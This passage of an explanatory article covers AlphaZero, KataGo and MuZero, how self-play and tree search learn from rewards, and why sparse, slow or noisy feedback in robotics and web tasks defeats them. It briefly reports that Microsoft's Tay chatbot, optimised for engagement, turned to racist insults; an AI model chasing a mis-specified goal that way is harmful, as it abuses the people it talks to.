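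KataGo also learned to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board. If a player loses because of a misjudged corner, the ownership of that corner shows where the mistake was, which the result alone doesn't. These targets are specific to Go, and Wu found that some handmade input features still helped. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that the best way to divide computing between games and searches in Go may not be best in chess.

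The fiftyfold saving applies to reaching ELF's level. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's later, stronger networks took over 15,000 GPU-days to train, compared with 513 for the original. In the same study, programs trained specifically to exploit KataGo's weaknesses beat it, so self-play had not prepared KataGo for every opponent.

By 2026 a single researcher could build a strong Go program. Jang's *AutoGo* reports that the best model won 77% of its games against the latest stable KataGo release. Jang received about $10,000 of donated computing credit and spent about $3,000 of it on the final training run. That $3,000 probably did not cover learning Go from scratch, since Jang recommends starting from human games or those of an existing program such as KataGo, and training by self-play alone is a separate experiment in the project's code.

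### Strong play and perfect play

A program can beat every available opponent without playing perfectly, and nobody can check Go or chess programs against perfect play from the opening. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026, Transactions on Machine Learning Research) used two smaller games, Connect Four and Chomp, in which a solver can identify the best moves. In Chomp, players take turns to pick a square from a grid and remove it along with every square below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left corner loses.

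Researchers trained AlphaZero three times on each game and board size, then compared its moves in 60 complete self-play games per setting with a solver's choices. In Connect Four, 78.5% of AlphaZero's moves were among the best available, but all 60 games contained mistakes, and the first usually came within the first two moves. In Chomp, the comparison covered only winning positions, since every move from a losing position loses. AlphaZero found a winning move 60.9% of the time on a 9×10 board and 47.4% on a 10×11 board, and its first move was wrong in every game.

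In sample games of Chomp on square boards, AlphaZero played perfectly. The first player can win on these boards by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner and then mirroring every reply. Rectangular boards have no such simple rule, and AlphaZero played well on them only near the end of the game, when few squares were left.

Kong and colleagues then added a loss term that trained the network to predict the solver's best moves. They did not change the search or the value targets.

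| Game | Best moves, AlphaZero | Best moves, with solver | Perfect games, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% | 60 of 60 |

Despite its perfect result, the solver-trained network found a best move in only 29 of 35 cases from randomly generated positions on the 10×11 board. Without the solver, giving the network the last three positions instead of one did not help on either board.

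An equally strong opponent may be part of the problem, because it often fails to punish mistakes. In 14% of the Connect Four positions where the player to move should have lost, that player won, so the value target was wrong. With the solver's advice added, the figure was 17%.

Each Chomp run used only 7,000 self-play games and each Connect Four run 14,000, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million in chess, so longer training might close some of the gap. The improvement in Chomp shows that the network could represent much better play than it had learned from its own searches, but reaching that level required a solver that already had the correct answers.

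## How feedback in Go differs from feedback in real tasks

AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi from their rules alone, but some researchers doubted that its method would work for other tasks. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," the computer scientist Pedro Domingos said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). The article describes several features of board games that make learning easier. Both players see the whole board, and the goal is easy to write as a number. Playing an equally strong opponent immediately shows the effect of any change in strategy. A program can also simulate the game perfectly, so it can play as many games as needed.

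Perfect simulation probably matters more than full information. Poker players can't see each other's cards, yet the program Libratus beat four professionals over 20 days in January 2017. Poker's rules are exact, so a program can still play out any number of hands. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working with robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that all the successes had come in worlds a computer could simulate perfectly. Simulators modeled the basic physics of a robot arm but missed the details of touch, so tasks like screwing on a bottle cap still required practice in the real world.

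Outside games, even the goal can be hard to write down. A self-driving car has to reach the right place, obey the law and weigh the danger to people, and its designers have to express all of that as a single score. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay in 2016 with the goal of engaging people on Twitter. According to Domingos, racist insults turned out to be the best way to do that, and Microsoft took Tay offline in less than a day.

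Silver and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero's approach applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. They also listed the knowledge a developer would have to replace for a different game, starting with perfect knowledge of the rules. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues added that Go's simple moves and two possible results may make neural networks easier to train.

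AlphaZero builds a tree of exact future boards, which is trivial in Go. In *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, the roboticist Gregory Stein (2018) pointed out that a robot with a camera would have to predict every possible video frame for hundreds of frames ahead, and video models at the time struggled beyond the first few. The robot might also spend a great deal of computation on whether to start walking with its left or right foot. Stein argued that more computing power would not be enough and that the robot needed a simpler description of the world.

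Stein and colleagues built an abstract description of the task for a simulated robot looking for a goal about 100 metres away in an unfamiliar university building. Each action consisted of going to a boundary between explored and unexplored space and searching beyond it. It had two possible outcomes, reaching the goal or having to choose another boundary. A learned model estimated the chance that each boundary led to the goal, and a tree search picked the action with the lowest expected cost. The robot avoided most offices, which are usually dead ends, and arrived much sooner than one that treated all unknown space as empty. Stein noted that the same description would be useless to a robot washing dishes. The researchers had found the right abstraction for one task, but how a program could find its own remained an open question.

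### Nine challenges of real systems

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine difficulties that keep reinforcement learning out of practical use, nearly all of which are absent in Go. A follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), presents simulated tests for all nine except explanation.

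| Challenge | In Go | In a real system |
|---|---|---|
| Few samples | AlphaZero played 21 million games in 34 hours | One time step can last from an hour to several months |
| Delays | The next position appears at once | A recommendation's true effect may take weeks to appear |
| Large state and action spaces | At most 362 moves, including a pass | A recommender system may choose among millions of items |
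| Safety constraints | Every legal move is safe to try | A robot must limit its speed and contact forces |
| Hidden or changing conditions | The board and recent moves show everything | Nobody observes the wear inside a motor |
| Unclear or competing goals | Win the game | Finish quickly, save energy and reduce wear |
| Acting in real time | The game waits for the search | A robot may need an action within milliseconds |
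| Learning from fixed records | The program can always play new games | A medical system has to start from existing patient records |
| Explaining decisions | Not needed to win | Doctors need to understand a proposed treatment |

Real systems rarely have a good simulator. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give two reasons. Some systems, such as the cooling plant of a data centre, are too complex to model properly. Others, such as a robot arm that has to assemble arbitrary objects, vary so much that modelling each case would be impractical. The agent then has to learn on the real system, where it gets fewer attempts and each one has consequences.

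### How much one attempt can reveal

Feedback density is the amount of usable learning signal that an agent gets per action or per episode. One way to measure it is in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Patel applies this to training by trial and error. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it succeeded provides on average

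H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits.

An even game of Go has a p of 1/2, so its result provides exactly one bit. For random presses on the four-digit keypad, p is 1/10,000, and the calculation is

H(0.0001) = 0.0001 × 13.29 + 0.9999 × 0.000144 ≈ 0.0015 bits.

The result of one evenly matched game therefore provides as much information as about 680 attempts at the keypad. Almost all of the keypad's information also arrives at once, because a failure provides about 0.00014 bits, while a success provides 13.3 bits, which is the entire code. An agent that picks a code at random each time needs 10,000 attempts (1/p) on average for its first success, and there is a 37% chance that the first 10,000 all fail.

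Patel compares this with being shown the right answer, which provides −log₂ p bits. In his example, a language model has to complete "The sky is" and starts with 100,000 equally likely words. A single labelled example shows that the next word is "blue", while learning by trial and error would take about 100,000 guesses to find it. The table gives both measures for several success rates, along with the average wait for a first success if each attempt takes 30 seconds.

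| Chance of success | Bits from trying | Bits from being shown | Attempts to first success | Time at 30 s each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 | 13.3 | 10,000 | 83 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 | 1,000 | 8.3 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 6.6 | 100 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 10 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 minute |

The figures for attempts are upper limits on how much can be learned from the result alone, and a training method may extract much less. They also show why demonstrations are so useful when rewards are rare. The plug-fitting robot that began with 20 demonstrations succeeded in about 23% of attempts after half an hour of training. At that rate, the result of each attempt provides at most 0.78 bits, not far below the result of a Go game.

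Robot developers now get much of this head start from data recorded elsewhere. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (2026), Jang describes the typical training data as millions of hours of first-person video, hundreds of thousands of hours recorded with special grippers, and tens of thousands of hours of people operating robots remotely. Developers then add only a few hours of demonstrations on the particular robot. Jang also reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 can perform some robot tasks without task-specific training. A robot prepared this way may rarely face odds of 1 in 10,000 on ordinary tasks, but it still has to carry out each attempt in real time.

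### Finding the move that mattered

A learner also has to work out which actions caused a result. AlphaGo's policy-gradient training made every move in a winning game more likely. In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Jang imagines a player who wins by 51 games to 49 because of a single better move. That move would be hard to pick out from some 30,000 others in the 100 games.

The score doesn't help much in finding the move, because luck alone typically shifts the result of 100 games between equal players by about five wins. It would take roughly 10,000 games to distinguish a true win rate of 51% from chance.

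Jang describes a standard way to reduce the noise. The training program subtracts the average result expected from each position, so that ordinary moves count for about zero and only moves that do better than average get credit. But this requires a good value function, one that accurately estimates the average result from every position.

Tree search uses a value function to compare moves directly. It can identify a better move as soon as it finds that the move leads to stronger positions, without waiting for a difference in the number of wins. AlphaZero's training loop also gives every position its own target, so 100 games of 300 moves provide 30,000 targets.

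This works only if the values at the leaves of the tree are informative. If the network has trained only on failed keypad codes, nearly all of the 30,000 targets will repeat the current policy, as they would for a Go program that always lost. Jang thinks AlphaGo is elegant mainly because its training never has to start from a success rate of zero.

Jang explains that StarCraft is difficult to search because developers don't have full control over the game program. For AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, DeepMind instead trained separate policies to beat particular opponents and used their moves as improved targets. This method doesn't require saving and restoring the game, but each of those policies still has to win sometimes to learn.

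Robotics has often relied on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from recorded experience. It works backwards from good outcomes, raising the estimated value of the actions that led to them. According to Jang, the main difference from MCTS is that Q-learning plans over paths the agent has already taken, while MCTS plans over paths it has not yet tried. Q-learning therefore needs no simulator, but it has no reward to pass back if none of the recorded attempts earned one.

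### How long a simulation takes

Latency is the time between trying an action and learning its consequence. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, or about 0.25 milliseconds each. AlphaZero took the same time per simulation in Go and 0.05 milliseconds in chess.

If a robot had to carry out each of AlphaZero's 800 simulations as a real attempt lasting 30 seconds, choosing a single action would take 800 × 30 = 24,000 seconds, or 6.7 hours. An episode with 190 such choices would take about 53 days. A web agent that waits three seconds for a page to load would need 800 × 3 = 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes, for one choice, even if each simulation needed only one page. These figures are illustrations, since nobody would run the search this way.

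A real robot can make few attempts during training. The plug-fitting robot took about 45 minutes to reach ten successes in a row. At 30 seconds per attempt, it could make 90 attempts in that time, about a ninth of the number of simulations AlphaZero used for one move.

AlphaZero's training used 5,000 chips to generate 21 million games in 34 hours, so each chip finished a game about every 29 seconds on average, close to the length of the imagined robot attempt. AlphaZero's advantage came from running thousands of games at once and from the roughly 120,000 simulations inside each game, assuming 150 moves. A laboratory would need 5,000 robots to collect attempts at the same rate, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that there is often only one copy of a real system. The assembly experiment could train with about 256,000 parallel environments only because they were simulated.

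An agent also cannot speed up a physical system to collect more data or pause it to search for longer, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note. They give AlphaGo as an example of a program that improves with more simulations but was not designed to choose actions at a fixed frequency. One earlier robot system did use MCTS under this limit, by returning the best action found so far whenever the robot needed one. Its choices improved when it had more time.

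Delaying an agent's actions or observations can hurt its performance more than delaying its rewards. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on four simulated tasks, in which the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart or make a two-legged, four-legged or humanoid body walk. Performance fell as they delayed actions or observations by up to 20 time steps. Reward delays generally had to reach about 100 steps before performance dropped significantly, although the humanoid was more sensitive.

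This fits the distinction between late and rare rewards, because the agents in these tasks received rewards throughout each episode. It also suggests that a delay in seeing what an action did can be worse than a delay in the reward. Each algorithm trained for 30,000 episodes per task, which would take 250 hours on a real robot at 30 seconds per episode.

The same experiments provide some evidence that more action dimensions can make a task harder but don't determine its difficulty by themselves. Learning was much faster for the pole on a cart, which has one action dimension, than for the humanoid, which has 21. But the four-legged body, with 12 dimensions, learned to walk faster than the two-legged one, with six, because it is more stable.

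### Costs beyond time

The duration of a real attempt doesn't include all the work involved. For example, a person may have to reset the task by hand after each attempt, and a tree search would need a reset for every simulation.

Attempts at a real task can also do lasting damage. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because losing a game did no harm, but random movements can break a robot or the objects around it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues explain that agents on real systems have to explore cautiously, so their data may cover very little of the state space. This makes a rare reward state even harder to find. Agents may not be able to learn what to avoid from past records either, because operators prevent most dangerous situations and may never have written down the limits they follow.

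The state of a real system is partly hidden, and it changes. A controller has no direct measurement of the wear on a robot's joints or the buildup inside a pipe. As a pump becomes less efficient, the same command produces a different result, so old data become misleading. Two robots of the same model may also respond differently to the same command. In Go, the current stones show almost the whole state. They don't show which repeated positions the rules forbid, so Silver and colleagues gave the network the last eight board positions.

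Noise increases the number of attempts needed to compare actions, even when nothing wears out. In Go, a move from a given position always leads to the same next position, so the search needs to generate it only once. Suppose a robot has two ways to grip a plug, one of which works 55% of the time and the other 45%. Determining which is better with reasonable confidence takes about 200 attempts with each grip. At 30 seconds per attempt, comparing these two actions at one point in the task takes more than three hours.

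Atari video games share some of Go's advantages and some of the difficulties of real tasks. A program can run them exactly and save their exact state, but many have no equally matched opponent, and in some an untrained player almost never scores. The table compares them with Go, the plug-fitting robot and a task on a live website. The robot's time per step assumes that 190 steps take 30 seconds, and the website's is the three seconds assumed earlier.

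| Task | Simulator | Restorable | Share of attempts rewarded | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Exact, from the rules | Yes | Every game has a result, and half of self-play results are wins | 0.25 ms per simulation, 0.2 s per training move |
| Atari game | Exact, from the game program | Yes | From nearly all to almost none, depending on the game | Can run faster than normal play |
| Fitting a plug | Approximate, especially for contact and friction | No, a person resets it | About 23% after half an hour, starting from demonstrations | About 0.16 s |
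| Task on a live website | Usually none that is exact | Usually not | Varies widely with the task and the agent | About 3 s |

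## Single-player tasks and learned models, from 2018

AlphaZero's training loop can run on single-player tasks, such as packing boxes, balancing a pole and playing most Atari games, but without much of what made Go easy to learn. In self-play, half of the results are wins, and the opponent improves along with the program. A single-player task stays equally hard throughout training. If the program fails every attempt, as a beginner may, or succeeds every time, as an expert may, the results don't show which actions were better.

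The size of the rewards also varies. A game of Go is always worth +1 or −1, but a good score is 21 in the Atari game Pong and more than a million in Atlantis.

### Competing against past results

*Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) used the program's own recent results in place of an opponent. The task was to pack a set of rectangles or boxes into the smallest possible bin. The program places one item at a time and receives no reward until every item is in place. The reward is then C*/C, where C is the bin's perimeter or surface area and C* is the same measure for a square or cube with no wasted space, so a perfect packing earns 1.

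The algorithm stores the last 250 rewards and sets a threshold at a chosen percentile, such as the 75th. A packing above the threshold counts as a win (+1) and one below it as a loss (−1), but a perfect packing always wins. If the threshold is 0.88, a packing with a reward of 0.89 is a win, but it will be a loss once the program improves and the threshold rises above 0.89. Ties are decided by a coin toss, since otherwise the program could keep winning without improving. The rest works as in AlphaZero, with 300 simulations per move.

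Ranking also magnifies small differences in reward. In the two-dimensional task with ten items, the best imperfect packing earned 0.96, which a value network can easily fail to distinguish from 1. Ranking can turn these two rewards into a loss and a win.

The benefit was clear in three dimensions. The table gives the average reward of the trained networks when they chose moves without search.

| Boxes | No ranking | 50th percentile | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
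|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.807 | 0.902 | 0.903 | 0.871 |
| 20 | 0.769 | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.832 |
| 30 | 0.770 | 0.844 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| 50 | 0.762 | 0.838 | 0.816 | 0.817 |

In two dimensions, the 50th percentile improved the average by at most 0.015, and the 75th did slightly worse than no ranking. Laterre and colleagues point out that a low reward may be due to a hard problem rather than bad packing. Their method therefore works best when all the problems are about equally difficult.

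Ranking produces useful wins and losses only if the results differ. Every complete packing receives some reward, so the program can compare its attempts from the start. On the four-digit keypad, there is a 98% chance that 250 random attempts all score 0. The threshold would then also be 0, and the tie rule would label each new failure a win or a loss at random.

### Rewards of unknown size

In cart-pole, a standard control problem, the agent earns a point for every step that it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Generalization and locality in the AlphaZero algorithm*, Deichler (2019) found that unmodified AlphaZero failed to learn this task. It failed because its search gives every untried action a value of 0, which is a sensible guess in Go, where 0 means an even game, but far too low in cart-pole.

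Suppose two actions each have a prior of 0.5, and the first one tried has a value of 20. With c at 1.5, the PUCT score of the untried action is 1.5 × 0.5 × √N, where N is the number of simulations so far. This score stays below 20 for more than 700 simulations, so the search keeps returning to the action it happened to try first.

The opposite happens in mountain car, where the agent loses a point for every step until it gets a car out of a valley. Untried actions look better than any already tried, so the search spreads its simulations over all of them. This wastes computation but doesn't necessarily prevent learning.

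Dividing all rewards by the highest possible total helped in cart-pole, but the results were unstable, and a developer may not know that total in advance. Deichler got better results by tracking the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns found during search and replacing Q with (Q − μ)/σ in the selection rule.

The thesis also tested how to divide a fixed amount of time between search and training. Larger trees gave the network more accurate targets but left less time to train it. Medium-sized trees did best in cart-pole, mountain car and a racing task, with three runs per setting.

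### How MuZero searches without a simulator

Both of these projects still used an exact simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's MuZero, which replaces the simulator with a learned model. AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to generate the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero's search uses the rules only to rule out illegal moves in the current position. Everything after that comes from three functions, all neural networks.

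- The **representation function**, h, converts recent observations into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. For Atari, the observations are the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them.
- The **dynamics function**, g, takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The **prediction function**, f, takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

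If o₁ to o_t are the observations so far and a^k is the k-th imagined action, then

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t),
r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k),
p^k, v^k = f(s^k).

The search starts from s⁰ and uses PUCT to reach the edge of the tree. It then calls g once to create a new node and f once to evaluate it. The backup adds any rewards along the way to the value of the leaf. Suppose the three actions on a path have predicted rewards of 0, 10 and 0, and the leaf has a value of 50. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, the path has a value of 0.997 × 10 + 0.997³ × 50, or about 59.5.

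MuZero deals with unknown reward sizes by rescaling the average values within each tree:

Q̄ = (Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min).

The lowest value found so far becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, so the same exploration constants work for Pong and Atlantis.

### How MuZero learns its model

MuZero chooses actions by search and stores the episodes it plays. In training, it picks a time step t from a stored episode and uses h to encode the observations up to that point. It then unrolls the model by applying g five times, once for each of the next five actions the agent took. At each step of the unrolling, training compares the model's predictions with three targets.

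| Prediction | Target |
|---|---|
| Policy, p | The visit shares π from the search the agent ran at that step |
| Value, v | The return z, calculated from later rewards |
| Reward, r | The reward u that the agent actually received |

In board games, z is the final result. Atari games can last for 108,000 frames, so MuZero adds up the next n = 10 rewards and estimates the rest with ν, the value that the search found ten steps later:

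z_t = u_(t+1) + γ·u_(t+2) + … + γ^(n−1)·u_(t+n) + γ^n·ν_(t+n).

The total loss adds up the errors in all three predictions at every step k of the unrolling, from 0 to 5:

loss = Σ_k (E_reward + E_value + E_policy) + c·‖θ‖².

At step k, E_reward measures how far the predicted reward r^k is from u_(t+k), E_value how far v^k is from z_(t+k), and E_policy how far p^k is from π_(t+k). The last term penalises large weights, as in AlphaGo Zero. In Atari, MuZero compresses large numbers before predicting them, so that a score of 10,000 becomes about 109. Training adjusts all three functions together, so h and g learn to keep information that helps predict the targets.

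The loss doesn't require the model to predict the next screen or the true state of the game, so the model can leave out details that don't affect rewards or decisions, such as a decorative background. However, this also means that MuZero learns about a reward only after reaching it. If every stored keypad episode failed, a model that always predicted 0 would make no reward errors, so training would not push it to represent an open door.

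A network can sometimes generalise from one reward to a similar one, but it needs some rewards to generalise from.

### Results in board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it in Go. But learning the rules can take extra experience. In *LightZero*, Niu, Pu and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaZero, MuZero and several variants across a wide range of tasks, and found that AlphaZero needed far less experience than MuZero in Connect Four and on a small Gomoku board. They recommend using AlphaZero directly if a simulator is available.

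The Atari test covered 57 games, with a separate network for each. MuZero ran 50 simulations on every fourth frame and repeated the chosen action until the next search. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of play at normal speed, in 12 hours on 40 TPUs. In the table, 0% is the score of a random player and 100% is that of a human tester. R2D2, the best earlier agent, did no planning.

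| Agent | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. A version called MuZero Reanalyze makes more use of each frame by searching stored positions again with the latest network.

More search at test time helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. In Go, it kept improving with searches of up to 10 seconds per move, although it had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and longer searches did slightly worse. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may be less accurate in Atari. The trained policy also played well without search, so it seems to have already learned much of what search could add.

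Search was more valuable during training. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the team replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning and removed the search, keeping the network size and the amount of training the same. This agent learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

### Games with rare rewards

MuZero's average scores were high, but it scored almost nothing in several games. The best-known is Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to make a long series of precise moves before earning any points. MuZero scored 0, compared with 4,753 for the human tester and 2,061 for R2D2. Even when episodes began from positions that human experts had reached, it averaged 57 points, compared with 4,182 for a human.

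Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) got better results with a newer version of MuZero, described in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*. They changed the design of the network and the method for updating its weights, and trained on 200 million frames. The table shows four games in which the original MuZero remained far below the human score.

| Game | Random | Human | R2D2 | MuZero, 2019 | MuZero, 2021 |
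|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 2,061 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 1,971 | 0.4 | 1,731 |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 5,323 | 15,300 | 100 |

The 2021 results show that MuZero's search does not always fail on Montezuma's Revenge, but they don't show that better planning solved the problem, because the improvement came with changes to the network and its training. The score in Private Eye fell. R2D2 scored in two games where the original MuZero got almost nothing, so an agent that planned with a learned model still had to find the first reward. Go-Explore, which returns to promising earlier states before exploring further, was designed for games like these.

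Niu and colleagues found the same difficulty in much simpler tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent moves between rooms and earns a reward only when it reaches a goal. In some of these tasks, MuZero made little progress within a million steps.

Their explanation is that a board game always ends in a win, draw or loss, which indicates how good the earlier positions were. In MiniGrid, every state before the goal has a reward of 0, and an episode can run out of time before the agent reaches the goal. Searching from these states may therefore reveal very little.

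They tested this explanation on two tasks, each with a limit of 300 steps per episode. One task had four rooms, and the other had a corridor and locked doors. Doubling the number of simulations did not help significantly. Making the agent's actions more random had mixed results that varied widely between runs.

A curiosity bonus worked best. The program trained one network to predict the output of another, whose weights were random and fixed. The prediction error is larger for unfamiliar observations, so the agent received a small bonus proportional to that error. The bonuses in one episode always totaled less than the reward for reaching the goal. An earlier version measured familiarity from MuZero's hidden states and performed poorly, probably because the meaning of those states kept changing during training. Switching to the original observations fixed this.

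### What planning contributes

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, by Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, examined each of MuZero's uses of search separately. They tested MuZero on eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go and three simulated control problems. In the table, 0% is the performance of an untrained network and 100% is that of the full MuZero.

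| Where MuZero used full search | Median performance |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; training targets looked one step ahead | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Search helped mainly during training, by giving the policy better targets and taking the agent to more useful states. At test time, it made a small difference in most tasks but a large one in Go and in Acrobot, a sparse-reward task where the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum.

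Deep search was often unnecessary. Trees only two steps deep were enough to train a reasonably good policy, even in Sokoban and Go. When MuZero ran 625 simulations per move at test time, far more than in training, its median performance was 4.7 percentage points lower than with its usual number of simulations. Replacing the learned model with the exact simulator raised performance only about two percentage points above the usual result.

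Planning thus had limits besides model errors. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action instead of following the policy, performance collapsed even with the exact simulator. The remaining source of error was the value function, which seems to be less accurate for actions that the policy rarely takes. The researchers warn that any planner that relies on the value function without the policy will have this problem in sparse-reward tasks.

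*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found a similar weakness in the learned model. The researchers trained 30 agents each on cart-pole and a lunar landing task, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. At states the agents had reached, the researchers compared the rewards the model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The model became less accurate as the actions differed more from those of the policy that had collected its training data.

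MuZero's policy prior reduces the effect of model errors by keeping the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. But reaching a rare reward usually requires actions that the current policy seldom takes. The prior directs the search away from these actions, and if the search tries them anyway, both the model and the value function are likely to be wrong.

Jinke He and colleagues conclude that MuZero can improve its policy only to a limited extent by planning with its learned model. They suggest that the model may instead help by giving the network a more powerful way to represent policies and values. This doesn't contradict Hamrick's results, because search can help at every stage of training even if each search improves the policy only a little.

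### Fewer simulations per move

MuZero's policy target is each action's share of the visits, which becomes unreliable when the search is short. With two simulations, the only possible shares are 0, ½ and 1. Every action the search hasn't tried gets a target of 0, even if it is the best one.

Gumbel MuZero, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2022, changes how the search divides its simulations and what the network learns from them. At the root, it draws a small set of different actions at random, favouring those with high priors. It gives each of them a few simulations, drops the worse half and repeats until one is left. The new policy target is

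π′(a) ∝ p(a)·exp(σ(Q(s, a))),

where σ is an increasing function that sets how strongly values affect the policy. Actions that the search hasn't tried get an estimated value in place of Q, so their targets don't fall to 0.

The three Go moves from earlier have priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.40. If σ multiplies the value by 10, the targets are about 0.53, 0.44 and 0.03. The second move gains probability because it has the best value, however many visits it received. If all the values were equal, the target would be the same as the prior, so the new method doesn't help when no reward has been found.

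According to He and colleagues, this kind of planning gave strong results in Go with as few as two or four simulations per move. Niu and colleagues found that, with few simulations, Gumbel MuZero did notably better than MuZero in Gomoku, a lunar landing task and two Atari games. With more simulations, it sometimes did worse, possibly because they had not tuned the equivalent of σ.

### Learning from less experience

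Two other lines of work reduced the amount of play that MuZero needs. The first extended MuZero Reanalyze, a version that computes new policy and value targets for old positions as the network improves. In 2021, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported median Atari scores of 1,332% with 2 billion frames per game, 1,006% with 200 million, and 127% with 20 million, or about 93 hours of play.

The same method can learn entirely from recorded episodes. Trained on recordings of an older agent, it matched or beat that agent in 44 of 46 Atari games. However, searching old data again cannot reveal a reward that the data don't contain. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that if an action never appears in the data, the model may be unable to learn its reward, which limits how far planning can improve the policy. They suggest using human demonstrations for games that are hard to explore, or repeatedly reanalysing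 the episodes with the highest rewards, but did not test either idea in that paper.

The second line began with EfficientZero in 2021. Its main addition is a consistency loss, which trains g so that the hidden state it predicts after an action matches the one h computes from the next real observation. The model therefore gets a training signal at every step, even when all the rewards are 0. EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of each reward separately, so it doesn't have to identify the exact frame in which a reward will arrive.

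Niu and colleagues tested these two changes separately. Adding the consistency loss to MuZero improved results in five of six Atari games. The loss helped most with ordinary images, made little difference when the input was a short list of numbers, and slowed early learning in noughts and crosses. Predicting total rewards improved results further in only two of the six games.

A later variant, Sampled EfficientZero, searches a sample of the possible actions so it can also handle continuous actions. It matched EfficientZero in Breakout, which has four actions, but did worse in Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine.

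In MiniGrid's locked-corridor task, MuZero with the consistency loss came close to the best possible score. Plain MuZero, EfficientZero and Sampled EfficientZero made no significant progress. EfficientZero has the same consistency loss, but it predicts total rewards instead of single ones. Niu and colleagues suspect that this held back its learning because total rewards were harder to predict in this task.

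## How tree search misses rare rewards, and attempts to fix it

MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge while planning with a learned model. Errors in that model may have contributed, but tree search can miss a rare reward even with an exact simulator, as the example of a simple lock shows.

### A lock with 20 switches

Suppose an agent has to open a lock by setting 20 switches in order, each up or down. Only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible settings opens the lock and earns a reward of 1. All the others earn 0. If the agent searches with random rollouts, there is a 91% chance that the first 100,000 all fail.

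A value network trained on these failures gives every position the same value. PUCT then spreads its visits roughly in proportion to the prior, as it does in Go when all moves are equally good. If the policy network gives "up" a probability of 0.7 for the first switch, about 560 of 800 simulations try up and 240 try down. The training target is then 0.7 and 0.3 again, so the network learns nothing from it.

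Longer searches don't change this. Schramm and Boularias (2024), in *Provably Efficient Long-Horizon Exploration in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use a 2020 result by Grill and colleagues that explains why. The visit shares under PUCT approximate the policy π that maximises

Σ_a Q(s, a)·π(a) + λ·Σ_a P(s, a)·ln(π(a) / P(s, a)).

The first sum is the expected value of following π. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior P. It is 0 when π equals P and negative otherwise. The weight λ shrinks as the search runs more simulations, so values count for more in a long search. But if all the values are equal, the first sum is the same for every policy, so the prior remains the best solution however small λ becomes.

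The search helps near the end of an episode, when it can try every remaining setting. With an even prior, 800 simulations fill the next eight levels of the tree and a little over half of the ninth. A program that starts a new search of this size before each switch would find the reward once it had set the first 11 or 12 switches correctly by luck, which happens in about one episode in 2,600. Finding the reward would therefore take about 42 million simulations, although the whole tree has only 2.1 million nodes.

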